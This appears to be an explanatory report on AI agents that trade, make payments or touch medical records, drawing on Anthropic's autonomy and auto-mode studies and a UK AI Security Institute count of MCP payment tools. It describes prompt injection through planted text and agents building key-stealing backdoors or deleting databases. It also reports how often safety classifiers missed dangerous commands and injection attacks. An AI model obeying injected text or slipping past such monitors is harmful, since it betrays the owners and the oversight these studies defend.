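# AI agents that act on money, medical records and security tests: the evidence from real deployments

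## What an autonomous agent is and how it gets access to money or records

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. Today's agents run on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their tools let them do things like read files, send emails, place share orders or write to a patient's chart. Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale. Other people and companies now let agents trade cryptocurrency and shares, make payments, work on medical records and probe computer systems for security holes, sometimes with little human approval.

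Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. The definition above follows the one Anthropic adopted there, and it covers both a program that looks up the weather and one that runs a portfolio. These programs differ partly in autonomy, meaning how far an agent decides and acts without human direction or approval. Anthropic treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment rather than of a model. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, likewise holds that an agent's configuration sets its autonomy, whatever tools it has. The same model with the same trading tool can be set to wait for a person to approve each order or to place orders all night without approval. A claim that a particular model "trades autonomously" therefore means little without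 information about how it was configured.

### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The program sends the model the user's goal, standing instructions and a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the inputs it takes. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to one tool in a fixed format, for example to get the current price of ether. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then produces another call or a final answer.

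Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes most agents as little more than this loop. The program can pause for a person at set checkpoints or when the agent gets stuck, and developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. The paper also warns that errors can compound, since each round builds on earlier ones.

The operating layer is everything around the model that shapes its actions: the settings, the prompt templates, the data the model sees and the checks on its orders. Two agents that use the same model can behave quite differently if their operating layers differ.

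Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Before that, developers had to write a separate connection for every new data source, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Under MCP, an exchange or a hospital software company runs a server, a program that publishes a list of tools. The chat application contains a client, which fetches the list, passes the model's calls to the server and brings back the results. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls MCP the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools.

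### One instruction, from user to exchange

Suppose a user types "buy 100 dollars of ether if the price falls 5 percent" into a chat application linked to an exchange account. Ether is the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and in this example it trades at 2,000 dollars. The instruction doesn't specify whether the 5 percent is measured from the current price, yesterday's close or the week's high. Unless the model returns a question to the user, its next call will be based on one of these readings. If it reads the current price through a tool and measures the fall from there, the trigger is 1,900 dollars.

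The model runs only when the program calls it, so it does not watch the market continuously. The program can call it every few minutes to check the price again. Or the model can immediately place a limit order to buy at 1,900 dollars or less, which stays at the exchange until the price reaches that level. The exchange's software then monitors the price, and the model's part is finished in seconds.

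Suppose the program wakes the model when the price of ether reaches 1,900 dollars. The model outputs a tool call that names the asset, the side (buy) and the amount. At that price, 100 dollars buys about 0.053 ether, so a model that orders 100 ether instead of 100 dollars' worth would spend 190,000 dollars. *SoK*, an April 2026 survey of security in agentic commerce by Mao, Wang and colleagues, lists unit conversion as one way an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still submit the wrong transaction. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, advises users in its documentation for agents to set the sum to spend if they want an exact cap on a market purchase.

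A person could approve the order after the model has output the call and before the client sends it. A human in the loop is a person who approves, steers or can stop an agent's actions. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, from the July 2026 version of the standard, recommends that there always be a human in the loop who can deny a call, and that applications display the inputs and request confirmation of sensitive operations. It words these recommendations as "SHOULD", in the capitals that the standard uses for defined terms. The previous version, the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), said that the application "must" obtain consent before any tool call, but it used lower case, and it makes the word binding only in capitals. It also states that the protocol cannot enforce its principles on consent. Whether our user sees a confirmation button depends on the application,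 and on whether the user has turned the button off.

Coinbase's software could then refuse the order. It checks every call against the permissions the user gave when connecting the agent, and reading prices and balances needs a different permission from placing orders. It also applies spending limits, and when a limit applies, it refuses any order it cannot value. The limits do not cover closing a position, automatic exits attached to an order, or conversions and transfers between the user's own portfolios. Custom limits were still "coming soon" when the product launched, according to The Next Web's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto*.

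Under MCP, when a call fails a check, the server sends the model an error message so that the model can correct the call and try again. This is sensible for a date in the wrong format. But if an agent's 100-dollar order is refused because of a cap of 50 dollars per order, an obvious next attempt is to place two orders of 50 dollars, and only a cap on the running total would stop them.

The purchase becomes final when the exchange matches the order with a seller. Until then, the user or the agent can cancel a waiting limit order, and Kraken, another exchange, gives agents with trading permission a tool to do so. Afterwards, the user can sell the ether at the current price, but that is a new trade with its own fees. The ether stays on the exchange's books. Sending it to an outside address would be irreversible, because no one can recall a confirmed blockchain transfer. Coinbase gives agents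 no tool for withdrawing crypto or cash, but Kraken does if the user grants a separate funding permission.

### Three kinds of access

The exchange account in the example is one way to give an agent access to something valuable. An agent can also hold the key to a wallet or a login to a records system. Some of these arrangements make it much easier than others to enforce the agent's delegated authority, meaning the limits a user has set on what it may do.

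| Access | What the owner can cap | What the owner can revoke | What someone can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet key | Nothing, with a bare key; amounts and timing, if a contract or signing service enforces them | Not the key; the owner can only move the remaining assets to a new one | Nothing, after the network confirms a transfer |
| Restricted account or card credential | Amounts, assets, and the right to trade or withdraw | The credential, at any time | Open orders and some card payments, but not a completed trade |
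| Login to a records system | Which records, reading or writing, and how many calls | The login, at any time | A wrong entry, if someone notices it, but not a disclosure |

A wallet is software that holds the keys to digital assets, and anyone who can use the keys can spend the assets. The network checks that a signature is valid, but not who or what produced it. Mao and colleagues point out that an attacker can talk a language model into misusing its credentials or revealing them. Revealing them is worse, because the attacker then no longer needs the agent. Their remedy is to keep the key in a separate signing component, which applies the spending policy to transfers the model proposes. An owner can also write caps and time delays into a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. Such caps are hard to tamper with, though changing them takes time and incurs fees. Requiring several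 signatures also helps, unless all the signers are agents running on the same model, since one trick may then work on all of them.

When an agent uses an account, the company that runs the account can refuse a transaction. Kraken advises users to set size limits and a list of permitted trading pairs on the API key, the password that software uses to log in. Limits on the key hold whatever the model outputs, whereas the model will probably, but not certainly, follow a limit written into the prompt. Similarly, if a user gives an agent a payment card, the issuer can cap or cancel it, and the cardholder can dispute a charge afterwards, which no holder of a wallet key can do.

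Read-only access is fairly harmless on an exchange, but it can itself do harm in a hospital, because nobody can take back a patient's history once it has gone to the wrong place. Stein mentions incidents in which working agents exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records and deleted live databases. Existing controls mostly limit the scope of an agent's access. An MCP server can show an agent only the tools that its login permits, so an agent with read-only scope never receives a tool for writing. The Agentic AI Foundation says that, under the July 2026 version of MCP, an agent's client credentials stay tied to the authorisation server that issued them, which makes them harder to reuse at another organisation.

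All these permissions share a weakness in that the tools can change after the user has agreed to them. MCP lets a server alter its list of tools while agents are using it. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), lists agents' ability to call new tools on their own while running as one of the protocol's risks.

### Advising, asking and acting alone

An advisory agent would tell the user about the fall in ether and perhaps recommend a purchase. An agent that acts after approval would prepare the order and wait for the user to approve it. An agent that acts alone would buy the ether, and the user would learn of the purchase from the account statement.

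Mao and colleagues reserve the term "autonomous financial agent" for the last. Their definition has four parts. The system runs on one or more language models and

1. keeps a persistent state that includes assets or means of payment, such as a wallet, an account or a delegated card credential;
2. plans and executes financial transactions independently;
3. needs no human approval for each transaction;
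4. interacts with outside systems such as blockchains, payment networks, exchanges or other agents.

The survey excludes chatbots that only give advice, which it calls advisory agents, and tools that require a person to confirm each trade, which it calls co-pilot systems. It also grades autonomy on four levels. At level 0, people take all the actions. At level 1, the agent executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. At level 2, the agent executes a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review them periodically. At level 3, people set only goals and constraints. These levels do not fully match the definition. A level 1 agent may make dozens of small purchases that nobody confirms one by one, which satisfies the third condition, yet the survey calls such an agent supervised.

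The definition also excludes bots that follow fixed rules, which the survey calls programmatic traders. Traders used these long before language models. The ether example needs some care, because a few lines of code could carry out the instruction. The user has already chosen the asset, the sum and the trigger, which leaves the model little to decide. If the user had written "grow these 1,000 dollars and keep the risk low", the model would have to decide what to buy. A person writes the rule that a bot uses to turn data into orders, and can read it and test it on past prices. But an agent's model works out the order when it acts, and may reach a different one from the same data on another day. Anthropic's engineers similarly distinguish agents from workflows, in which a language model does some of the work but code fixes the sequence of steps, though a company can sell either as an "agent".

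Agents are also vulnerable because they read text. A bot that compares two numbers can receive a false price, but not new written instructions. An agent takes in news, web pages, documents and messages through the same channel as its user's instructions, and a model does not reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, which the agent then obeys as if its user had written it. Mao and colleagues describe hidden instructions in news articles, social media posts, the names of crypto tokens and messages from other agents. Attackers have already used prompt injection to steal from agents with wallets. Records systems are also exposed. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes how a document planted in a company's knowledge base could lead a model to delete a database.

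### Why evidence from real use is hard to get

Production means use with real money, patients or systems, as opposed to simulation or evaluation. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. The company that provides the model sees the tool calls, because its model produces them, and it may see the text that comes back. But a simulated exchange can return the same confirmation as a real one, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell whether the trades its model orders take place. It also cannot see whether a person reviews the output later in the customer's own system. Counting tools doesn't rely on the provider's data but has a similar limit, since Stein could observe downloads of MCP tools but not whether anyone called them.

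Anyone can look up a blockchain transfer, its amount and the addresses on both sides, so the outcome is unusually well documented. The signature shows that someone used the private key, but not whether a model, a fixed script or the owner acting by hand chose the transfer. A project that wants to advertise an autonomous agent has some reason to leave this vague.

Hospitals and banks could in principle close both gaps, since their own logs record the instruction, the action and the consequence. They publish little of this, and confidentiality is a legitimate reason not to. The logs may also be incomplete. The NSA's concerns about MCP include poor approval procedures and limited audit logging, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. Even a complete list of an agent's tool calls would not show why the model made them, which Mao and colleagues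 regard as an obstacle to the audit trails that financial rules require.

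## Anthropic's study of nearly one million agent actions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy examined how much people let agents do in practice. Most evaluations of autonomy rely instead on capability benchmarks, which test what an agent can do, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure agents. The study used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, and data from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

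The API sample covers many industries, but Anthropic cannot reliably link one call to the next, so it had to judge each call on its own. It can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but nearly all of the work in them is programming.

### How Claude scored the calls

Privacy constraints prevent Anthropic's researchers from inspecting customers' data by hand, so Claude scored each call in context for risk and autonomy, both from 1 to 10. The researchers checked the scoring against internal data where they could. A risk score of 1 means there would be no consequences if the action went wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appeared to follow explicit instructions, and a high one means it operated independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

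Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement rather than fixed criteria for each level, so that the scores could reflect considerations nobody had anticipated. As a result, the scores are more useful for comparing actions than for assessing one action alone. A cluster scored 4.4 is riskier in Claude's judgement than one scored 2.2, but not necessarily twice as risky, and neither score can be converted into a probability or a sum of money.

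These are some of the clusters that Anthropic published as examples of high average risk or high average autonomy:

| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as normal features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patient records for users who request them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
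| Gaining extra privileges and stealing credentials, as a "red team" | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic expects many of the riskiest clusters to be evaluations, in which a tester has an agent attack a practice target. Claude's scores do not distinguish these tests from production use, so the backdoors' score of 6.0 may reflect very little real danger. Even a reliable "evaluation" label would not prove that a call was harmless, because some security tests have reached real systems.

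The list also leaves out rare uses, because Anthropic excludes any cluster with too few customers or too few distinct calls. One firm's trading agents or one hospital's pilot would not appear, however many calls they made.

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the analysis on their own, because only the company has the traffic. But in February 2026 it began a pilot with outside partners, in which researchers write a fixed set of questions and Claude answers them about a sample of conversations. The first partners were groups Anthropic already knew and trusted.

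### Why autonomous trading scored as low risk

Agents that traded cryptocurrency with little human direction had risk scores only slightly above those of agents that sent meeting reminders, and half those of agents that looked up patient records on request. Anthropic doesn't explain this, but there are several possible reasons. Claude may have seen signs that some trades were simulated or that the sums were small. A losing trade also mostly hurts the person who set up the agent, whereas a leaked medical record hurts a patient who had no say. The score is also an average, so if the cluster mixes price checks with orders, low scores for the checks could hide high scores for the orders. For example, eight price checks that score 1 and two orders that score 7 would average 2.2, the trading agents' score.

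*Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for rating the risk of agents, leads to the opposite ranking. Its impact scale also runs to 10, the score for an agent that can write directly to a trading system with no human confirmation. Pure retrieval with no further action gets a 1, so an agent that only displays patient records would be near the bottom. The rankings differ because this framework rates what an agent's access allows, while Claude rated what a single call appeared to do. The framework's approach seems more useful for setting limits, since an owner has to set them before knowing which calls the agent will make. But a scale that puts reading medical records at 1 clearly leaves out the harm of disclosure, which Claude's scores seem to reflect.

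Scoring calls one at a time also hides losses that build up. Suppose an agent manages 1,000 dollars and makes 40 trades a day of 100 dollars each, losing 0.3 percent per trade to fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Each trade costs 30 cents, which most people would call low risk. After 30 days the costs come to 360 dollars, more than a third of the original sum, even if the agent's guesses about prices were no worse than chance. Similarly, an agent that buys the same token ten times, each time with a tenth of the account, ends up with the whole account in one asset.

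Anthropic acknowledges that it could not reconstruct how single actions combine over time. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for deciding when an agent should stop or ask for review, assesses the whole run instead. Even a run may be too short for judging a trading agent, since a program may start the agent every few minutes for only seconds at a time. It is probably better to assess the account's activity over weeks or months. The exchange and the owner have that record, but the company that supplies the model does not.

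### What the averages cover

Anthropic found that 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73 percent of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

In a sample of this size, 0.8 percent is about 8,000 calls. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so some of the 8,000 are probably much less serious than a blockchain transfer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible step is probably well above 0.8 percent, because a task can take dozens of calls. If irreversible calls occurred at random, a task of 50 calls would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one, but these calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. Sampling by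 call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A coding agent that makes 200 calls to edit and test a program gets 100 times the weight of a payment agent that makes one call to check a balance and another to send the money.

The true share of calls with human involvement could be above or below 73 percent. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no human involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. Many transcripts contain text by people who aren't steering the agent, such as the user messages that a moderation agent reads. Because almost all the errors inflate the count, Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But the count leaves out any later review in the customer's own systems, so it could also be too low.

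Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Cosmic, a software vendor that summarised the study, puts finance and accounting at 4.0 percent, or about 40,000 calls. Even if all of those had run without a person, the overall figure could still have been 73 percent. We can therefore learn very little from the averages about how closely people supervise agents that handle money.

People also appear to supervise agents less on harder tasks. They had some involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security holes. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also bring the harder tasks.

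### How programmers supervise Claude Code

Claude Code edits a programmer's files and runs commands. At the time of the study, by default it asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

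Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the data also fit less flattering explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each step.

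Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. At an interruption rate of 9 percent, the agent worked without interruption in 91 percent of turns, and the study cannot show whether anyone was watching during those turns.

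The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, which gave users little time to step in. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of these stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in only 11 percent did it ask for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A later Anthropic study extends the data to April 2026, with about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but it also covers only Claude Code.

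These findings are unlikely to carry over to medicine or finance. People can test software by running it, and can review it before release. Anthropic expects the shift from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking the agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it.

Interrupting a coding agent two minutes after a bad edit still helps, because the edit usually stays on the programmer's machine for a while and the programmer can restore the old version. An exchange will have filled a market order long before then. Traders also get worse feedback than programmers, because a reckless strategy can make money for weeks in a rising market. The owner may trust the agent more the longer this goes on.

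### Approving every action, or only some

Anthropic recommends that developers monitor agents after release, train models to recognise their own uncertainty and give users simple ways to see and redirect what an agent is doing. It advises regulators most firmly against requiring people to approve every action, which it argues "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene.

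The February study supports this only weakly. It shows that experienced programmers stop approving each step, but it does not compare how much harm occurs with and without that approval. People drop many safety habits as they gain experience, and they are not always right to do so.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, provides better evidence. In auto mode, a classifier (an automated check) reviews each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic had found that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, but that alone shows little, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The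 testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier caught 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a careful owner would probably catch more than 13.6 percent. The low stakes don't explain the decline within a session as easily. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline "approval fatigue", meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

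Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and a model graded the harm.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but he points to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that the classifier would have let through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic reports that an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Apollo Research, a safety company, had more success getting broader synthetic attacks past the classifier, which still missed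 7 percent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

In auto mode, each call is still reviewed, now usually by a model, so it differs slightly from the monitoring that Anthropic recommended in February. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans, but the August figures come only from Claude Code.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells agents, and an agent that waits for approval gets less done. When it launched the feature in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic called approval of each action a safe default but complained that users could not start a large task and walk away. In August it told business customers that auto mode users ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic also designed most of the comparisons and chose which to publish. None of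 this makes the results wrong, but an independent group should repeat the experiment with the testers, preferably on something other than code.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree with Anthropic that users stop attending to what they approve, but they blame the way companies design and deploy agents. They want developers to add friction at strategic points and help users keep track of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to notice fatigue. They fault Anthropic for relying on instructions at the start and on the agent's own decision to consult the user.

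Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have sharper instincts for when to step in, whereas Mitchell and colleagues review research in which prolonged use of automation erodes the skills and attention that oversight requires. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits Mitchell and colleagues' account, but it happened within single sessions. Following the same users for months and counting the dangerous actions they catch would provide better evidence of how experience affects oversight.

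People can approve only the actions that matter most, rather than all or none of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and proposes checkpoints based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers could relax these checkpoints for agents that have proved reliable. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also calls for human oversight of high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that frequent or rushed requests make reviews worse. Some developers already work this way. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agent products, 7 of 35 participants had users confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions. One agent asked before running a function that deleted a policy.

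Irreversible actions deserve separate treatment because monitoring comes too late for them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that asking a person for input after such an action notifies them but gives them no control over it. It also warns that someone who reviews every call may miss the one consequential call among hundreds.

Requiring approval only for irreversible calls might avoid this problem. If 0.8 percent of calls are irreversible, as Anthropic's figures indicate, such a rule would interrupt the user once in 125 calls on average. The current approval rate of 97 percent is weak evidence of how people would treat such rare prompts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents to them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users are evidently reading the plans, though they may often reject them for reasons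 of taste.

Such a rule would suit some agents badly. An agent that pays invoices in cryptocurrency would ask for approval at every payment, and the person approving would tire of the requests again. It would be better for that agent to ask only when the running total passes a set sum. Someone would also have to decide in advance which tools count as irreversible, because an agent misled by an attacker may misjudge that too. A trading agent that needs approval to sell at three in the morning may lose its owner money, because the price could fall a lot before the owner wakes up.

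Anthropic argues against "requiring particular forms of involvement", which seems to rule out even a requirement limited to irreversible actions. But its evidence concerns approval of every action. In its August announcement, Anthropic still advises users of auto mode to personally review Claude's actions when they involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The same advice seems to apply to large money transfers and changes to a patient's treatment.

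## The UK study of tools that let agents move money

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has counted the tools that developers publish for agents, whichever model the agents run on, whereas Anthropic can count only its own models' calls. In a March 2026 paper for the institute, Stein classified 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024, when Anthropic released the protocol, and February 2026. Part of the work was a trial with the UK's financial authorities, who wanted to spot early signs of agents making payments. One fear is that many agents could withdraw deposits at once and cause a bank run, though Stein describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far.

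### How the count works

Stein searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for projects that mention "mcp server" and that at least one user had starred, and took more candidates from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the documentation of the 73,338 candidates, discarded those that weren't really servers and extracted a name and description for each tool. This left 19,388 servers. The count relies on what developers wrote about their servers, and some of the tools they describe may not work.

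Claude next sorted the tools by their direct impact:

- A perception tool reads data, such as a price or a database entry.
- A reasoning tool analyses or plans, as a calculator does.
- An action tool changes something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or placing a trade.

Human validators with degrees in machine learning agreed with 81 percent of these labels. Claude also labelled each server as narrow-purpose if it gives access to one constrained environment, such as an exchange, or general-purpose if it gives access to something like the open web. Agreement on that label was 72 percent.

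To estimate how much was at stake, Stein had Claude match each tool to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The database lists 18,796 tasks, too many for the model to process at once, so Claude chose one of 12 broad fields, then a group of tasks within it, then a single task. Each task belongs to an occupation, and workers are surveyed for the database about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein used their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, to rate the tools, and counted scores above 75 as high stakes.

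This rating describes a human job, so a tool that reads accounts and a tool that pays bills get the same score if Claude assigns both to accountants. In medicine, Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually supported the less risky parts of the work, such as processing images rather than authorising prescriptions. Matching a tool to a single task is also fairly unreliable, and an error can give the tool the wrong occupation.

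Finally, Stein estimated use from monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers. The figures came from NPM and PyPI, two public registries from which programmers install software packages. Each download of a server counts as one use of every tool on it.

### More tools that act, mostly for software

Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, they rose from 21 to 71 percent. Most of the increase came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Only 36 percent of published tools could act, and about half could only read.

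These shares depend heavily on a few products. Thirteen servers accounted for 79 percent of NPM downloads, and the top 13 on PyPI accounted for 43 percent. If a popular browser server has 20 tools for clicking and typing, each installation adds 20 to the count of action-tool uses, even if the agent only opens one page. Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few popular servers could affect the results.

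Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Part of the gap between downloads and calls probably exists because programmers are the most likely to install packages themselves. The IT share was about 80 percent on Smithery, which also records the use of servers that need no installation. Business management, finance and customer service together had 18 percent of the tools but 5 percent of server downloads. Healthcare had 1,642 tools and under 1 percent of downloads.

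Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Stein calls finance an outlier because high-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than a curve fitted to all occupations predicts. This is weak evidence because the curve explains only about 3 percent of the variation between occupations, so many of them must lie far from it. The count of payment tools is more direct evidence.

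### Payment servers

For this count, Claude gave each server a score from 0 to 4 for "payment autonomy":

| Score | What the server offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No payment function | Desktop Commander, which runs commands on a computer |
| 1 | Information about payments | Reading balances and past transactions from a bank account |
| 2 | A payment request | Creating a link through which someone else can pay |
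| 3 | Payment through another company | Paying through Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Direct payment | Sending cryptocurrency from a wallet |

Stein reports that servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. However, the caption of the growth chart refers to servers with "any tools for payments", which could include those that only display balances. An online summary by Stein's institute gives figures of 46 in January 2025 and over 1,200 a year later.

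Payment servers seem to have grown at roughly the same rate as everything else built on MCP. Their number rose 34-fold, while the total number of public tools rose 36-fold over the same period, from about 4,900 to 177,000. The increase alone therefore does not show that developers were turning towards payments. By February, payment servers made up 8 percent of all the servers in the dataset.

The evidence for a shift within finance is better. An earlier analysis in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered over 1,000 finance servers published between December 2024 and July 2025. Servers that could execute transactions made up a growing share of new releases, and that share rose most sharply in the final month. Stein also finds a trend towards tools that pay directly in cryptocurrency. This worries financial regulators because they have less oversight of such transfers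 and the payer has fewer ways to reverse them.

Publishing a server has also become much easier. The share of new servers with traces of AI assistance in their code history rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. A programmer can now have a coding agent write a payment server with little effort, so a new server is probably weaker evidence of demand than it was at the start of the period.

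### Scoring one server by hand

One example Stein gave Claude was base-mcp, a server for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The example lists six tools, which check a balance, look up a transaction, estimate a fee, send tokens, deploy a smart contract and call a function in a contract. The user supplies the wallet's private key.

Checking a balance and looking up a transaction are clearly perception, while sending tokens and deploying a contract are clearly actions. Estimating a fee could be perception, because the tool queries the network, or reasoning, because it calculates something. Calling a contract function is harder to classify because some functions only return a number while others move money, and the description doesn't specify which ones the agent will call. Action is the safer label, which makes three of the six tools action tools. A download of the server therefore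 counts as three uses of action tools, even if the agent only ever checks balances.

The choice of occupation is also debatable, because a single server might both send tokens, which looks like finance, and deploy contracts, which looks like programming. Stein assigns each server to the most common field among its tools, so a server that can empty a wallet could end up under IT. The 5 percent of downloads in business and finance may therefore exclude downloads of some servers that move money.

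The example gives base-mcp a payment score of 4, partly because it can send a transaction "without external approval". This is the most questionable judgement, because the server may have no approval step but the application that connects to it can still ask the user to confirm every transfer. Nobody can tell from the server's documentation whether it does. Since autonomy depends on configuration, as Stein also holds, the score would be better described as a measure of access to payments. An agent that pays through Stripe unsupervised would use a server that scores 3, even though it has more autonomy than a closely supervised agent using a server that scores 4.

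Desktop Commander, which lets an agent run any command on a computer, gets a 0 because it isn't focused on payments. But an agent could use it to run a script that sends cryptocurrency, and an agent with a browser can fill in a checkout page. Stein accepts that the method cannot track what agents do with general-purpose tools. Such tools grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, so the payment count probably misses a growing share of the tools that let agents move money.

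Six human validators agreed with 83 percent of Claude's payment scores, but this is weak evidence that Claude scored payment servers accurately. A random sample of 100 servers would include only about eight payment servers, so Claude could reach a high rate of agreement mainly by recognising that the other 92 had nothing to do with payments. Because payment servers are rare, even a low error rate could also inflate their count. If Claude wrongly gave a payment score to 2 percent of the other servers, those errors would account for roughly 350 of the 1,578 servers it identified as payment servers.

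### From a download to a completed payment

Monthly downloads of MCP servers grew from 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026. Each download is an installation. A typical example is a programmer adding a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. A company whose test system sets up 200 new machines a day could produce 6,000 downloads a month without making any payments.

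One popular server lets agents trade through MetaTrader, a platform for retail traders. More than 80 percent of its downloads came from Cyprus, which could reflect hundreds of traders or one broker whose machines keep reinstalling the package.

Even after a real user has installed a payment server, the agent may never call it, or may call it only to read a balance. If the agent tries to pay, the user may refuse the request, the payment may fail, or it may go through on a test network, where the tokens are worthless. Stein warns that the download data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what they use routinely.

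The count also misses a lot of real use. The download figures exclude MCP servers that exchanges host themselves, however many customers connect their agents to them. They also exclude connectors that come with chat applications and copies that companies store internally. If a bank builds a private payment tool for its own agents, the tool does not appear in the dataset. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what agents are able to do. The results do not set a minimum for actual use, because many of the published tools may be unused.

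For this reason, Stein focuses on trends and relative shares. This helps only if the relation between downloads and use stays fairly stable. For example, if companies moved from installed packages to hosted servers, downloads could fall while payments rose.

### What a regulator can learn early

The main advantage of counting tools is that it shows new developments quickly. A developer published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chat application and eight months before OpenAI did. A wallet server for Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and the official version followed in April. According to Stein, surveys of regulated companies can take months or a year longer to pick up such a development.

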